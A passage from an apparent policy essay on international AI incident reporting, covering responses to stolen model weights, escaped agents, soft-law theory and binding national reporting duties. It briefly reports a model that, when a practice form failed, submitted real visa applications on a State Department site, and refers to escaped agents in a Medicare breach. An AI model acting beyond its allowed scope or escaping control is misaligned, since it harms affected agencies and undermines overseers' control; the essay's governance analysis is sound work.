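Now suppose a developer in A discovers that an intruder has copied its model weights to a rented server in B. The time available to respond depends on how fast the intruder can make another copy. A one-terabyte file takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit connection, and about 13 minutes over a ten-gigabit one.

The alert should go only to B and the hosting company. It should contain the server's address, the account, a digital fingerprint of the files, and a request that the company disconnect the server from the internet without opening or deleting anything. Many hosting companies could do this under their own terms of service. If this one refuses, B's police need a legal power to act on a foreign request within minutes, which an alert cannot create.

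If the thief has already made other copies, a later alert can only help others prepare. If A's developer says nothing, there may be no alert, because no hospital in B would notice an intruder. A duty on developers to report is therefore even more necessary for model theft than for escaped agents. B's government also has to be willing to help, and it may not be if the thief works for it.

### Can rules work without penalties?

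In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal treat the strength of law as a matter of degree. Rules can be more or less binding and more or less precise, and governments can give outsiders more or less power to interpret and apply them. Weaker rules are easier to negotiate, leave governments more control, and are easier to revise when nobody yet understands the problem. Abbott and Snidal think such rules can lead to stronger ones but are often worth having for their own sake.

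An AI network could be non-binding and still precise. Members could promise to acknowledge alerts within an hour and to include ten specified facts in every alert they send. The Paris Declaration is neither binding nor precise on these points.

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that governments usually try to keep their agreements because they negotiated the terms to suit their interests, and because following an agreed rule is easier than weighing the pros and cons each time. When governments break a rule, it is often because the wording is unclear, they lack the means to comply, or they need more time. In those cases, clearer rules, technical help and openness about performance work better than sanctions, which are expensive and rarely used.

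This explains Australia's handling of the Medicare breach well. Staff took nine days to tell the prime minister's office because their procedures did not cover escaped agents, and a fine would not have helped them recognise one. The same explanation also fits the many countries that have no office for AI incidents.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that governments may comply with so many agreements because they mostly sign ones that ask little of them. Downs and colleagues measure an agreement's depth by how much it changes what governments would have done without it. Deeper agreements bring larger benefits but give members more reason to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

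An AI network's overall compliance rate could easily be misleadingly high. Suppose its members should have sent 100 alerts in a year and sent 95. If 90 of the 100 concerned scams and software flaws that embarrassed nobody, and members sent all of those, they sent only five of the ten that would have hurt them. Compliance would be 95 per cent overall but 50 per cent for the alerts that would have hurt members.

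The two accounts mostly apply to different parts of the network. Recipients often fail because they lack staff, powers or instructions, which help can fix. In the example, A's company and government stay silent because speaking up would hurt them, and training won't change that. Promises to answer queries and join drills may work without penalties, but a government's promise to report its own leading company probably won't.

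### A first step or a substitute?

Supporters of a voluntary network point out that it could start soon. EconoTimes quotes Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, calling his proposed pilot's approach "practical and flexible". The Frontier Model Forum favors keeping some sharing voluntary because it sees information sharing as a continuous two-way exchange that should stay separate from formal reports about particular incidents. Engineers may speak less freely if anything they say could start an investigation.

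Others want rules that someone can check. By November 2026, 30 countries and the European Union had endorsed the September call for control of frontier AI, which asks UN members to explore an institution able to "enable verification". The Future Society responded with five recommendations, the first being verifiable rules and the means to check them. It also argues that countries outside the US-China race could build the verification technology. Verification could show whether a country that reports no incidents has had none or is hiding them, but it would take much longer to build than a contact list.

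Governments can support both approaches. Two weeks before he proposed the pilot, Wong called for an independent global body that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten requirements, according to *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies* (Zaidi, 2026).

Critics worry that governments will set up a non-binding network and never move on to binding rules. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that recent efforts, including non-binding codes, risk documenting the present balance of power instead of changing it. The Future Society's experts similarly said that reporting requirements without enforcement may record incidents faster without preventing them. A government under pressure to regulate could point to its membership of a network as evidence that it had acted.

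Voluntary systems have only sometimes led to binding rules. The nuclear guidelines of 1985 became a treaty, but only after a disaster, and a late voluntary warning helped persuade Australia to prepare binding rules. The nuclear trafficking database has remained voluntary since 1995. To keep an AI network from staying voluntary even if it works badly, its founders could schedule a review after two years. The secretariat would look at the serious incidents that had become public and publish the share that had first appeared in a member's alert. If that share was below an agreed level, members would have to open talks on a binding duty. They could still refuse to accept one, but the published figure would make it harder for them to present the network as a success.

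### Binding at home, voluntary abroad

A mixed design would put binding duties on companies through national law and leave sharing between governments voluntary. Governments can fine and inspect companies, which they cannot do to one another. Gomez and colleagues' escalation criteria would fit this design because they are meant as a common reference that leaves each country free to respond under its own laws.

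In the hypothetical incident, A's law would require the company to report the escape within 24 hours of discovering it, keep the evidence, and stop the agents when officials told it to. The law would also have to require the company to answer officials' questions immediately during an attack, because otherwise it could take the full 24 hours. B's and C's laws would let their officials freeze a server at another country's request. All three countries' laws would let officials pass on confidential reports.

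Few countries host frontier AI developers, so a few national laws would cover most of them. But the United States, where many are based, has no federal law that clearly requires them to report AI incidents. Existing criminal law does not make up for this. As Fischer and Presta point out, the main US hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted by itself.

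The White House has moved in this direction without a new law. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the response to an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over the summer. The department processed none of them. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing a process for reporting them to the federal government. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

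That process would inform the US government, but not the governments of Australia or Kenya. If sharing between governments stays voluntary, alerts can get stuck with the home government, which may delay a warning to protect a company or to use a newly discovered weakness for its own spying.

National law could partly solve this without a treaty by requiring developers to notify foreign victims directly, at the same time as they notify their own government. Data protection laws in many countries already make companies tell people when a leak puts them at serious risk. Under a similar rule with a short deadline, OpenAI would have had to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach weeks earlier than it did. Governments would probably insist on a national security exception, which would have to be narrow or it could cover most of the incidents that matter. The rule would also work only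 when the developer knows who the victims are.

Two duties would still need an international agreement. A government would have to warn others when an AI incident in its territory is likely to harm them, as the nuclear convention requires for radioactive releases. It would also have to freeze stolen weights on request, whoever stole them. Neither duty looks achievable while the United States and China compete over AI, although their agreement to set up an incident channel suggests that narrow deals are possible. Drafting both duties now, as Chatham House advises, would at least give governments a text to work from after a disaster.
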